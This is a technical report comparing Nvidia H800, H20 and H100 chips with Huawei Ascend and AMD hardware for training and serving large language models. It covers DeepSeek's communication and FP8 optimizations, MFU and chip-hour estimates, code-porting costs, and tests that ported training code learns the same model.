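**Reserving part of the chip.** An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that run its programs. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of them, or 15 per cent, to move data between InfiniBand and NVLink, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The matrix circuits in those 20 units sit idle while they move data. The engineers also wrote some of the communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips, so that it would interfere less with the other units. This work would be useful on an H100, though the best number of reserved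 units might differ.

**Overlapping communication with computation.** Even after these changes, communication between servers took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek ran the two at the same time using a schedule called DualPipe, which divides each batch into micro-batches and feeds them into the sequence of chip groups from both ends. While a chip calculates for one micro-batch, its reserved units transfer data for another. If a stretch of training needs an hour of arithmetic on the whole chip and an hour of communication, doing one after the other takes two hours. With perfect overlap and 112 of the 132 units calculating, it takes about 1.18 hours.

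DualPipe also reduces the time chips spend waiting for work from their neighbours. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and half of that time is spent computing the changes to the weights, the report's formulas for 16 groups of chips give an idle time equal to 45 forward passes under 1F1B, a common older schedule, 15 under the newer ZB1P and 14 under DualPipe. Most of DualPipe's advantage over ZB1P must therefore come from running communication at the same time as computation. DualPipe requires a second copy of the model's weights, which DeepSeek had room for because each chip held only a few experts.

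Training in FP8, an eight-bit format, halves the data sent to the experts, but their results still return in 16 bits, so total expert traffic falls by a quarter. FP8 also speeds up computation, which leaves less time for communication to overlap with it.

Like the H100, the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when its matrix circuits add up FP8 products. In DeepSeek's test on matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 products. It also scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of a whole matrix. In trial runs, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss in a 16-bit run.

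Published figures allow a rough estimate of how efficiently the retuned code used the chip. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek's technical report gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. Together these imply 386 trillion useful operations a second per chip, or an MFU of 39 per cent against the 16-bit peak. Most of the matrix arithmetic used FP8, which has a higher peak, so utilisation measured against the applicable peak was nearer 20 per cent.

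Nvidia's own test of a 175-billion-parameter model on H100s reached 42 to 47 per cent. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes Turkish legal models trained on H100s with Nvidia's standard software, reports a median of 18.7 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model. The models are too different for these figures to rank the chips. The figures do suggest that poor tuning on an H100 can slow training more than the H800's slower links do for a team that tunes well.

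### The H20 and the ridge point

The H20 matches the H100's NVLink speed and has slightly faster memory, but only 15 per cent of its arithmetic rate. The chip's ridge point, which is its peak operations per second divided by the bytes per second it can read from memory, shows which work the lower arithmetic rate slows. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this ratio "maximum arithmetic intensity".

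| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100, H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |

If a task does fewer operations per byte than the ridge point, memory bandwidth limits its speed and some arithmetic circuits sit idle. Above it, the arithmetic rate is the limit. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so the operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens processed together. An H100 must process about 295 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, and an H20 only 37. These counts stay the same in FP8, because both the arithmetic rate and the number of weights read per second double.

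Training processes thousands of tokens together, far above both chips' ridge points, so arithmetic speed is the limit and an H20 can do at most 15 per cent of an H100's work per hour. DeepSeek's main training run took 2.664 million H800-hours, or about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. At the same model FLOPs utilization (MFU), 2,048 H20s would need about a year. A recipient could retune the code to raise the MFU somewhat, but could not exceed the chip's peak rate.

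Retuning for the H20 would also go in the opposite direction from retuning for the H800. The same traffic takes no longer on an H20 than on an H800, while the arithmetic takes nearly seven times as long, so communication is much easier to hide behind computation and tensor parallelism becomes practical again. Reserving 20 multiprocessors for communication would be wasteful, because the H20 has fewer of them and is short of arithmetic capacity. Code that DeepSeek tuned for the H800 would run correctly on the H20, but some of the optimizations that worked best on the H800 would slow it down.

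**Serving** has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, so a long prompt gives the chip thousands of tokens to process together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each one. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) compared the phases by varying a modelled chip's specifications. Faster arithmetic greatly sped up prefill but barely helped decode. Raising memory bandwidth from 800 to 2,000 gigabytes a second cut prefill time by 14.3 per cent, and a further increase to 3,200 cut it by only another 3.5 per cent. Decode was much more sensitive to bandwidth.

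Here are the best possible times for one user of a 70-billion-weight model stored in FP8, calculated from the chips' peak ratings:

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 1,000-token prompt | 0.07 s | 0.47 s |
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 s | 4.7 s |
| Generate a 500-token answer | 10.4 s | 8.8 s |

The H20 takes 9.2 seconds with the short prompt, against 10.5 for the other chip, and 13.5 seconds with the long prompt, against 11.2. The two chips tie when the prompt is about eight times as long as the answer. The H20 therefore suits a chatbot that answers short questions, but not a system that reads long documents and writes brief summaries.

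Commercial services handle many users at once. Each reading of the weights produces a token for every user, so the operations per byte rise with the number of users. In the example above, the H20 loses its lead at about 44 simultaneous users, because its arithmetic then takes as long as the H100 takes to read the weights.

Memory often keeps the number of users below that. The software stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation in the KV cache. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) notes that larger batches use the chip better but need more memory for this cache. Zhao and colleagues put the cache of Qwen-2.5 72B, an open Chinese model, at 327 kilobytes per token. With its weights in FP8, that model leaves 8 gigabytes free on an H100 and 24 on an H20, enough for about 24,000 and 73,000 tokens of conversation. The H20 could therefore hold three times as many conversations of the same length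 as the H100. This advantage shrinks when several chips share one copy of the weights, because the weights then take up less memory on each chip.

A model's design can also cancel the H20's advantage in generating text. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to 70 kilobytes per token by storing, in each layer, a single set of 576 numbers shared by all 128 attention heads (parallel units that each capture different relations between tokens). In the usual serving method, every head does its own arithmetic on the shared numbers, which comes to about 242 operations per byte read. That is just below the H100's ridge point and more than six times the H20's. By this calculation, this step would take an H20 about five and a half times as long as an H100. The model's expert subnetworks raise a similar problem. DeepSeek reports that each expert usually handles up to 256 tokens at a time during generation,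 with memory access as the bottleneck. On an H20, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at 37 tokens per expert.

A recipient with several kinds of chip can divide the work among them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that run prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (generating text) on separate groups of chips, sending the KV cache from one to the other, and reports substantial gains in throughput per GPU. DeepSeek already split the work this way using only H800s, with at least 32 for prefill and 320 for decode. A company that owned both H800s and H20s could run prefill on the H800s and decode on the H20s, as long as the model's operations per byte stayed low enough to suit the H20. Chinese developers do serve large models on this kind of chip. vLLM's *Hy3 preview*, a guide to running a 2026 model from Tencent, names the H20-3e, a version with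 141 gigabytes of memory, for deployment on eight GPUs.

### Hunyuan-Large

The best-known claim of a large training run on H20s is about Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024. It has 389 billion weights, 52 billion of them active for each token. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) presents the model as proof that Chinese developers can train leading models on chips that the export rules allowed.

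Gupta and colleagues' direct evidence is the README, the introductory file in Tencent's code repository, which they say names the H20 as the training chip. They cite Tencent's technical paper for the model's performance, but not for the hardware. They also tried to identify the chip from the released scripts. The scripts use Nvidia's communication library, which rules out AMD, and BF16, which rules out Nvidia chips older than the A100's generation. The scripts also use a form of direct transfer between GPUs that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. Gupta and colleagues concede that they cannot narrow down the chip any further from the code alone. An A100 or an H100 would fit the scripts just as well, and Tencent researchers had reported using both in other work.

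The scripts may not come from the main training run. A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, describes the accompanying DeepSpeed framework as a way for users to fine-tune the finished model. Fine-tuning is a much smaller job than training from scratch, so the scripts are weak evidence of how Tencent divided the model or used memory in the original run.

The claim is still plausible. If Tencent used 7 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the run would need about 2.2 trillion trillion operations by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. At an MFU of 40 per cent, that is roughly 10 million H20-hours, or 85 days on 5,000 chips. A company of Tencent's size could have done this. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company, both much smaller than Tencent, had 30,000 H20s.

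If the README is right, Tencent made up for slow chips by using many more chip-hours. The same run at the same MFU would need only about 1.5 million H100-hours, so the case would not show that the H20 is nearly as good as the H100 for training. Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak rating is 15 per cent of the H100's for the arithmetic that limits training.

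### Whether these designs help on unrestricted chips

Several of DeepSeek's methods should work about as well on H100s as on H800s. Sending each token to at most four servers reduces InfiniBand traffic, and Nvidia's standard H100 servers have the same InfiniBand speed per chip as DeepSeek's servers. The FP8 methods address a weakness that both chips share. DeepSeek claims that DualPipe saves time even in models with little communication, though its idle time differs little from ZB1P's, which suggests the gain there is modest. Avoiding tensor parallelism is the choice most specific to the H800, since tensor parallelism slows training much less on an H100.

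According to CSIS, the analyst Ben Thompson thinks DeepSeek's methods suit slow links so well that the company probably did train on H800s, as it claimed, and not on banned H100s. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an engineer with H100s would also have had good reasons to limit InfiniBand traffic.

Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack with links that carry 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Zhao and colleagues calculate that exchanging data with the experts in one layer, for a batch of 32 tokens per chip, would take 121 microseconds over InfiniBand and 6.7 microseconds over the NVL72's links. They derive upper limits of 67 and about 1,200 tokens a second for each user, and say that nobody had tested the higher figure. If all of a model's experts fit within one such rack, a rule that limits traffic between servers would save little time. The group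 scaling for FP8 will stay useful for longer, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips support a similar method in hardware. That support is weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because Nvidia announced it before V3 came out.

There is better evidence that developers outside China used DeepSeek's work. In early 2025 CSIS reported that researchers at American universities had reproduced some of the results and that American AI companies were adapting the techniques. It added that some American companies had already discovered some of the techniques independently but had not published them.

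DeepSeek also released working code, including DeepEP, its library for sending tokens to experts, and DeepGEMM, its FP8 matrix kernels. Nvidia has built DeepEP into at least one of its own tools. NVIDIA's *hy 3 preview*, a guide to fine-tuning the Tencent model, uses a ready-made configuration with "deepep" in its name. The open serving systems vLLM and SGLang, both started by researchers at American universities, also support DeepEP. An American developer with unrestricted Nvidia chips can therefore use communication code written for the H800 without porting it, though these examples don't show what the closed American laboratories use in their own training runs.

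## Rewriting code for a different kind of chip

DeepSeek's communication library for the H800 works on an H100 without a port, but it does not run on a Huawei Ascend chip. A compiler that translated CUDA into Ascend instructions would solve only part of the problem, because CUDA kernels also divide work and store intermediate results in ways that depend on hardware the Ascend lacks.

### How the two designs differ

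An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, and each can keep up to 2,048 threads in progress. A thread is a sequence of instructions with its own small store of numbers. Threads run in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction on different data. When one group waits for memory, the multiprocessor switches to another that is ready. The programmer mostly describes what one thread does and starts enough threads to keep the hardware busy.

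An Ascend 910C has fewer, larger cores of two kinds. Its matrix cores, built around what Huawei calls cube units, multiply matrices. Its vector cores do other arithmetic, such as additions and exponentials, on long rows of numbers at once. Separate data-movement units copy numbers between main memory and each core's own buffers, and a scalar unit calculates addresses. The programmer has to plan each copy and start loading the next block of numbers while the core works on the current one, because the chip does not fill the time spent waiting for data by switching among thousands of threads.

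*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the AI training platform team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes the two parts of an operator written in AscendC, Huawei's kernel language. One part runs on the server's ordinary processor, where it sets the block sizes and divides the work among cores. The other runs on the AI chip, where it copies data and does the arithmetic. The two parts have to agree, so a programmer can rarely change one without checking the other.

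Code organized for a GPU can give correct results on an Ascend chip but run slowly, so a recipient who tests only for correct output would miss the problem. The team had written a kernel for normalization, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, in the Ascend version of the GPU language Triton. The kernel gave correct results but split the work into 4,096 small blocks, a natural choice on a GPU. When the team rewrote it in AscendC with 48 blocks, each handling several rows, the time fell from 2.3 milliseconds to 0.31.

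Missing or slow library routines cause further work. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei used Ascend chips to train models that read images and text. Like the team behind Intern Lumina U2, Huawei's engineers had to replace a GPU attention library with Huawei's own attention operator. Convolution also ran slowly in version 8.0 of CANN, so they replaced it with an equivalent matrix multiplication and adapted the tool that converts saved weights. Since Huawei's own engineers needed these workarounds, outside developers should expect to need them too.

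### Attention on both chips

Attention shows the difference well because it alternates between matrix multiplication and other arithmetic. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys of other tokens to get scores. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, which the model uses to average the tokens' values. For 8,192 tokens, one attention head produces 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each. Fast kernels on both chips avoid storing all these scores by processing one block of keys and values at a time and keeping a running result.

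| Step | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Load keys and values | Copy them into a multiprocessor's shared memory | Copy them into a matrix core's buffers |
| Multiply queries by keys | Matrix circuits leave the scores in the threads' registers | The matrix core writes the scores to memory that all cores share |
| Apply softmax | The same threads do it in place | A vector core reads the scores and writes back the weights |
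| Multiply weights by values | Matrix circuits take the weights from the registers | A matrix core reads the weights back |
| Update the running result | The same threads do it | A vector core does it |

The extra transfers on the Ascend, which the H100 avoids by keeping the scores inside the multiprocessor, can slow it a lot. Suppose each query, key and value has 128 numbers. A score then takes 256 operations to compute and another 256 to use. If the matrix core passes the score on as a four-byte number and the vector core returns a two-byte weight, writing and reading both moves 12 bytes, which is about 43 operations per byte. The 910C's ridge point is about 234 operations per byte, by the estimated ratings in the chip table. If all these transfers went to main memory, the matrix cores could therefore reach less than a fifth of their peak. A shared cache catches much of the traffic, so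 good kernels do better, but programmers have to choose block sizes that fit in the cache and keep both kinds of core busy at once.

Huawei supplies a fast kernel for ordinary attention, so a recipient with a conventional model doesn't have to write one. Newer designs are harder to port. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion weights, uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier text. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some of the model's layers compress every four tokens into one entry and pick 1,024 entries for each query. This saves arithmetic, but the chosen entries may lie anywhere in memory. GPU threads can each fetch from a different address, but Ascend's data-movement units work best with long, continuous stretches of memory.

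In the Shenzhen team's profile of V4-Pro, the backward pass of sparse attention took 16.9 per cent of computing time, more than any other operator. Its vector arithmetic was active only about a tenth of the time. The team found that neighbouring queries picked almost the same entries, but the kernel fetched them again for each query. They rewrote the kernel to process several queries together, read the entries in order, and pass some results between cores in two bytes instead of four, which made it 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. That is a modest gain for a difficult rewrite, and it suggests that sparse attention would still be slow on this chip after a competent port.

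Huawei said in September 2025 that its next-generation Ascend 950 chips would also support programming with threads and read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. Both changes should make GPU-style code easier to port, but kernels written for the 910C would need retuning.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

*SLAI T-Rex* measures how much these differences slow a large training job. The Shenzhen team ran V4-Pro on CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system that joins 384 910C chips with fast links. They started from DeepSeek's finished weights and trained all of them further to improve the model at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. By the team's own measurements, the run reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11.67 per cent with the open-source recipe and 34.22 per cent, or 2.93 times as much, after the team's changes. The team planned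 to release its optimized kernels separately, and outsiders would need them to repeat the result.

Communication took 40.8 seconds in the profiled run, or 52.2 per cent of the time the chips spent running kernels of any kind.

| Reason for communication | Seconds | Share of device kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting layers' matrices, and combining results from different data | 19.7 | 25.2% |
| Passing work between successive groups of layers | 15.0 | 19.2% |
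| Sending tokens to experts and back | 5.9 | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2% |

Sparse attention took about a quarter of the remaining time, more than the main dense and expert matrix multiplications together. Those multiplications already kept the matrix cores 85 to 95 per cent busy, so speeding them up would have gained little.

Much of the communication between devices came from a shortage of memory. For each weight, the team's optimizer, AdamW, keeps a high-precision copy and two running averages, which together take 12 bytes. For 1.6 trillion weights, that is 19.2 terabytes, enough to fill 300 devices with 64 gigabytes each. (A 910C has 128 gigabytes, but the team counted each of its two dies as a device.) To make everything fit, a simple plan would have to split each layer's matrices among four devices, which would then exchange results constantly.

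The team moved the optimizer's data to the servers' ordinary memory and brought it back in pieces. While the chip updated one piece, the system fetched the next and returned the previous one. The team reduced communication by splitting the attention matrices between only two devices and keeping each expert whole. In each expert layer, the chips have to work out how many tokens each expert will get before sending the tokens out. The team used this wait to run the shared expert, which every token passes through anyway.

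An optimization written for one chip can be a poor choice for another. The Shenzhen team rejected a variant of DualPipe, the schedule DeepSeek wrote to hide expert traffic on H800s. Expert traffic was only 14.5 per cent of the team's communication, and the schedule would have required every device to hold a second portion of the model in memory, when up to 54.6 of the 64 gigabytes were already in use. The team chose an older schedule that divides the layers more finely, which reduces the time devices spend waiting for each other.

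A recipient can anticipate this kind of mismatch with a formula in *DeepSeek-V4*. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro does 6 × h × d operations and moves 3 × h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the expert's inner width, 3,072. The transfers can therefore fully overlap with computation if the chip's peak rate divided by its link speed is at most 2 × d, or 6,144 operations per byte. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H800 sending over InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes a second has a ratio of about 19,800, which is above the limit. A 910C with about 400 gigabytes a second in each direction has a ratio of about 1,900, which is below it. The formula is consistent with the Shenzhen profile, in which expert traffic was the smallest of the three main communication costs. DeepSeek dropped V3's limit on the number of servers per token when it designed V4.

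The profiled step launched 206,503 computing kernels. More than half finished in under 20 microseconds, and many only copied numbers or converted them between formats. Each launch requires some preparation on the ordinary processor and usually a round trip to memory. The team merged chains of such kernels into single AscendC kernels that keep intermediate results in the core's own buffers. The table adds up the forward and backward measurements for the three operations the team rewrote this way.

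| Operation | Before (s) | After (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections (V4's extra paths between layers) | 4.91 | 2.07 | 2.4× |
| Activation function in the experts | 2.29 | 0.41 | 5.5× |
| Rotary embedding (encodes each token's position) | 3.02 | 1.06 | 2.8× |
| Total | 10.22 | 3.54 | 2.9× |

Some of the waste had little to do with the chip. One line of Python converted the hyper-connections' input from 16 to 32 bits, which doubled the data that later steps had to move. The team also made changes specific to Ascend. For example, rotary embedding is usually written with complex numbers, but the 910C has no native type for them, so the team rewrote it with real numbers.

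The team credits the rise in MFU to changes in the parallelism plan, better coordination between the Ascend chips and the ordinary processors, and changes to the kernels. The timings allow a rough estimate of the kernels' contribution. Merging kernels saved 6.7 seconds, and faster sparse attention, developed partly by an AI agent that the team built to tune kernels, saved about 1.4 more. Total kernel time was about 78 seconds, so these savings would make a step only about 12 per cent faster. Even if smaller kernels saved as much again, the gain would be about 26 per cent. Most of the near-tripling therefore probably came from the parallelism plan, the handling of memory and the coordination with the ordinary processors, so a recipient who hired only kernel programmers would miss the largest gains.

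The team's long stability test used V4-Flash, a smaller model with 284 billion weights, on 128 devices. It ran for 800 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number, and the loss fell steadily. Training also improved the larger model's performance in operations research, as the team intended. Its average score on four tests in that field rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent, while its scores on general tests mostly held steady or improved.

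This was post-training, which adjusts a finished model. Pre-training, which builds the model from random numbers, takes much longer. The 800 steps covered at most 0.84 billion tokens, while DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. The arithmetic for each token is much the same, so the MFU is useful evidence about the speed of pre-training on similar hardware. The stability test is much weaker evidence that a pre-training run would stay stable for months. DeepSeek's engineers ran into repeated loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's error, while pre-training V4. Going back to an earlier state did not stop the spikes from recurring, and the engineers had to change how the model routed tokens and limit extreme values. Anyone repeating the pre-training on Ascend would have to distinguish such spikes from faults introduced by porting the code.

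### Converting MFU into chip-hours

The cost of a slow port follows from a short formula:

**chip-hours = useful operations / (peak rate × MFU)**

Useful operations are the total number of operations that the model's mathematics requires. The peak rate is one chip's rated operations per second times 3,600, which gives operations per hour. MFU is a fraction between 0 and 1. At the same peak rate, the open-source recipe needs 34.22 / 11.67 = 2.93 times as many chip-hours as the tuned one.

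Training V4-Pro on another trillion tokens would take a recipient 2.94 × 10²³ operations, or six per token for each of the model's 49 billion active weights. The table is based on the 910C's estimated rating of 750 trillion operations a second, or 2.7 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and an assumed MFU of 40 per cent for the H100.

| Setup | MFU | Chip-hours | Days on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, open-source recipe | 11.67% | 933,000 | 39 |
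| 910C, tuned | 34.22% | 318,000 | 13 |
| H100, well tuned | 40% | 206,000 | 8.6 |

The untuned 910C run takes 4.5 times as many chip-hours as the H100 run. The H100's higher peak rate accounts for a factor of 1.3 and the difference in MFU for a factor of 3.4, so in this example most of the loss comes from software that a recipient can improve. After tuning, the 910C needs about 1.5 times as many chip-hours as the H100.

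For a pre-training run the size of V4-Pro's, 33 trillion tokens, the same tuning would save about 20 million chip-hours. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 44 days instead of 128. A team planning one short fine-tuning run might reasonably accept the slow recipe, but few companies could spare the extra chip-hours for pre-training. The formula leaves out failed runs and restarts, which may add more time on a less familiar platform.

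### What a port to AMD has in common with a port to Ascend

A port to AMD's GPUs shows which of these difficulties come with any change of platform. In late 2025 the American company Zyphra described how it pre-trained ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights, entirely on AMD's MI300X chips and networking. The model is small, with about 760 million weights active for each token, but Zyphra trained it from scratch, so the case covers all of pre-training.

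AMD's MI300X runs groups of threads much as Nvidia's chips do. AMD's programming language, HIP, closely follows CUDA, and a translation tool converts most CUDA source code automatically. PyTorch accepts the device name "cuda" on AMD chips. The translated kernels usually run, but may be slow. AMD's chips execute threads in groups of 64, and each of their compute units has 64 kilobytes of shared memory, while an H100 multiprocessor has 228. Two 128-by-128 blocks of 16-bit numbers fill AMD's 64 kilobytes and leave no room to load the next pair, so a programmer has to choose the block sizes again.

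Zyphra also chose the model's layer sizes to suit the MI300X, measured the network's speed for each kind of data exchange, and built its own tools for recovering from faults. Each pair of the eight chips in an MI300X server has its own direct link, so two chips that exchange data only with each other use one seventh of each chip's link bandwidth. A parallelism plan designed for an Nvidia server, where any two chips can use their full link bandwidth, may therefore work badly on an MI300X server.

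| Task | Nvidia to AMD MI300X | Nvidia to Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel source code | Translate, then retune | Rewrite |
| Movement of data inside the chip | Mostly the same approach | Plan each copy by hand |
| Steps that mix matrix and other arithmetic | Stay within one compute unit | Pass between separate cores |
| 8-bit floating-point training | Possible, with a slightly different format | No hardware support |
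| PyTorch support | In PyTorch's main code | In Huawei's separate adapter |
| Parallelism plan | Choose again | Choose again |
| Fault recovery and network tests | Redo | Redo |

The last two rows apply to almost any new platform, and they account for much of the work that Zyphra and the Shenzhen team describe. The Ascend is harder in the rows about kernels and data movement. Number formats also matter because they affect how much memory a model needs. DeepSeek stores V4's expert weights in 4 bits and computes with them in 8. At 16 bits per weight, V4-Pro takes up 3.2 terabytes, so the weights alone fill 25 of the 910C's 128-gigabyte packages.

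### The record of pre-training on Ascend

Huawei has pre-trained language models on its own chips since at least 2021, when it announced PanGu-α, which has up to 200 billion weights and was trained on 2,048 Ascend 910s. Two reports from 2025 are more relevant to current models. The first described Pangu Ultra, which uses all 135 billion of its weights for every token. Huawei said it trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, at an MFU of more than 50 per cent. The second covered Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture of experts with 718 billion weights, 39 billion of them active. Huawei said tuning raised the MFU from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent on about 6,000 chips.

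If these figures are right, Ascend chips can do large pre-training runs at a respectable speed, but mixture-of-experts models use them much less efficiently than simpler models do. The 30 per cent is close to the Shenzhen team's 34, which makes both figures more believable, though they come from Huawei and a team working closely with its software. Huawei also chose the shape of Pangu Ultra MoE by simulating how different designs would run on Ascend, whereas a recipient of someone else's model has to work with the shape it already has.

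Huawei's claims met one public challenge in July 2025, when an anonymous group alleged that the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model, were too similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to be independent. Huawei denied the allegation and said it had not built the model by further training another company's model. The dispute did not concern the two larger models, but it shows why a training run's starting point matters, since a model can be described as "trained on Ascend" even if someone else did the most expensive part of the training on other chips.

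Chen and colleagues describe MindVL as trained end to end on Ascend. They ran every stage of their own training there, but took the part that reads images from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and the language part from Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V3. Only the small component connecting the two started from random numbers. The 8-billion-weight version matched Alibaba's comparable model, averaging 86.5 to its 86.4, with about a tenth of the training data, not counting the data used to train the inherited weights. MindVL is therefore better evidence that weights from other platforms, including DeepSeek-V3's, can be trained further on Ascend than that a model can be trained there from scratch.

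The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after R1's success, but that it could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper also gave slow data labelling as a reason for R2's delay. The account is compatible with Huawei's success in training Pangu on Ascend, because Huawei could design its models around the chip and fix its own software, while DeepSeek had a codebase built closely around Nvidia's hardware.

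Other Chinese developers have since claimed complete training runs on domestic chips. China Telecom says it trained its TeleChat3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model with 105 billion weights, entirely on Ascend. In January 2026 Zhipu AI announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Huawei chips from start to finish, though one of the model's two main parts began from the weights of an earlier Zhipu language model. Intern Lumina U2 is another 2026 example, but a much smaller model. These cases are evidence that Ascend can support pre-training, but none is an independently verified run at the scale of V4-Pro.

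### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4

V4-Pro would be such a case if DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, but public accounts of which chips it used conflict. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. In February 2026, Reuters quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells. According to other press reports, DeepSeek used both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

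*DeepSeek-V4* names no chip in its account of pre-training. It mentions Ascend directly only once, when describing a method for overlapping expert traffic with computation. DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The reported speed-ups, mostly 1.5 to 1.73 times, are for running the model, including generating answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of the code for this method.

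The technical details suggest that DeepSeek did most of the training on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek checked new kernels bit for bit against hand-written CUDA ones, and its attention kernel relies on a way of sharing memory between multiprocessors that Nvidia introduced with the H100 generation. The report also refers to an existing FP8 training framework, and Huawei did not plan to release an Ascend chip with FP8 circuits until 2026. DeepSeek also wanted pre-training, post-training and inference to give bit-for-bit identical results, which would be extremely difficult across two architectures that add numbers in different orders.

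DeepSeek could still have used Ascend for experiments, for generating answers in reinforcement learning, or for a part of post-training that the report leaves out. But the public information about V4 doesn't prove that a leading laboratory has moved its pre-training to Huawei chips. The Shenzhen project is firmer evidence about Ascend, because its team names the chip and publishes a profile of the run.

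## Testing whether ported training code learns the same model

A high model FLOPs utilization (MFU) does not guarantee correct results. *SLAI T-Rex* reports an MFU of 34 per cent on Ascend, but code that reaches that figure could still train a worse model than the original code does on Nvidia chips. Exact agreement is too strict a test, because results from two correct platforms almost never match to the last digit, so engineers have to tell harmless differences from harmful ones.

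### Where the differences come from

A computer stores a fractional number much like scientific notation, with a few digits and a power of two. BF16 keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds to BF16 after each step:

| Order | After the first addition | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| (256 + 1) + 1 | 257, rounded to 256 | 257, rounded to 256 |
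| 256 + (1 + 1) | 2 | 258 |

The number 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256, so the first order loses both ones.

Chips usually add at higher precision than this, so real errors are much smaller, but they arise in the same way. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. Kernels for different chips divide that sum into different blocks, so they add the products in a different order. Splitting a layer over eight chips instead of four changes the order again.

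Fused kernels add further differences. A fused kernel can keep intermediate results at 32 bits inside the chip, while separate kernels would round each one to 16 bits before storing it. The fused version is often more accurate, but its results no longer match the original's. Chips also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials.

Most rounding errors do little damage because their signs are random, so they largely cancel. Over 10,000 additions, random errors of size e add up to roughly 100e, but errors that all have the same sign add up to 10,000e. A small, consistent bias can therefore do more damage than a larger random error.

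Defective hardware can also corrupt a result without stopping the run. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta attributed six interruptions to such silent corruption. That count excludes any faults Meta did not detect.

### The tests, from single operations to benchmarks

The simplest test runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the new chip and compares the result with a 64-bit calculation on an ordinary processor. Engineers should measure the old chip's error against the same reference, since the new chip only needs to be about as accurate as the old one. Rounding a single result to BF16 can change it by up to 0.4 per cent, so an error of 0.3 per cent is normal, while 5 per cent across most outputs suggests a bug. The inputs should include data from a real training run, because random test numbers rarely contain the extreme values that cause errors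 in low-precision formats. This test would catch a reversed attention mask, but not mistakes in how the software combines operations or moves data between chips.

Engineers then load the same weights into one layer on both platforms, feed in the same batch, and compare the outputs of the forward pass and the gradients of the backward pass, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. Repeating this with the layer split across several chips also exposes errors in communication between chips.

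In a mixture-of-experts layer, a rounding error can send a token to a different expert when two experts have nearly equal scores, such as 0.5001 and 0.5000, and this can change the token's output a great deal. Engineers can force both platforms to use the same experts for the comparison and separately count how often routing differs without this constraint. A one-layer test still misses optimizer errors and problems that appear only after the weights have changed, such as values that grow too large for their number format.

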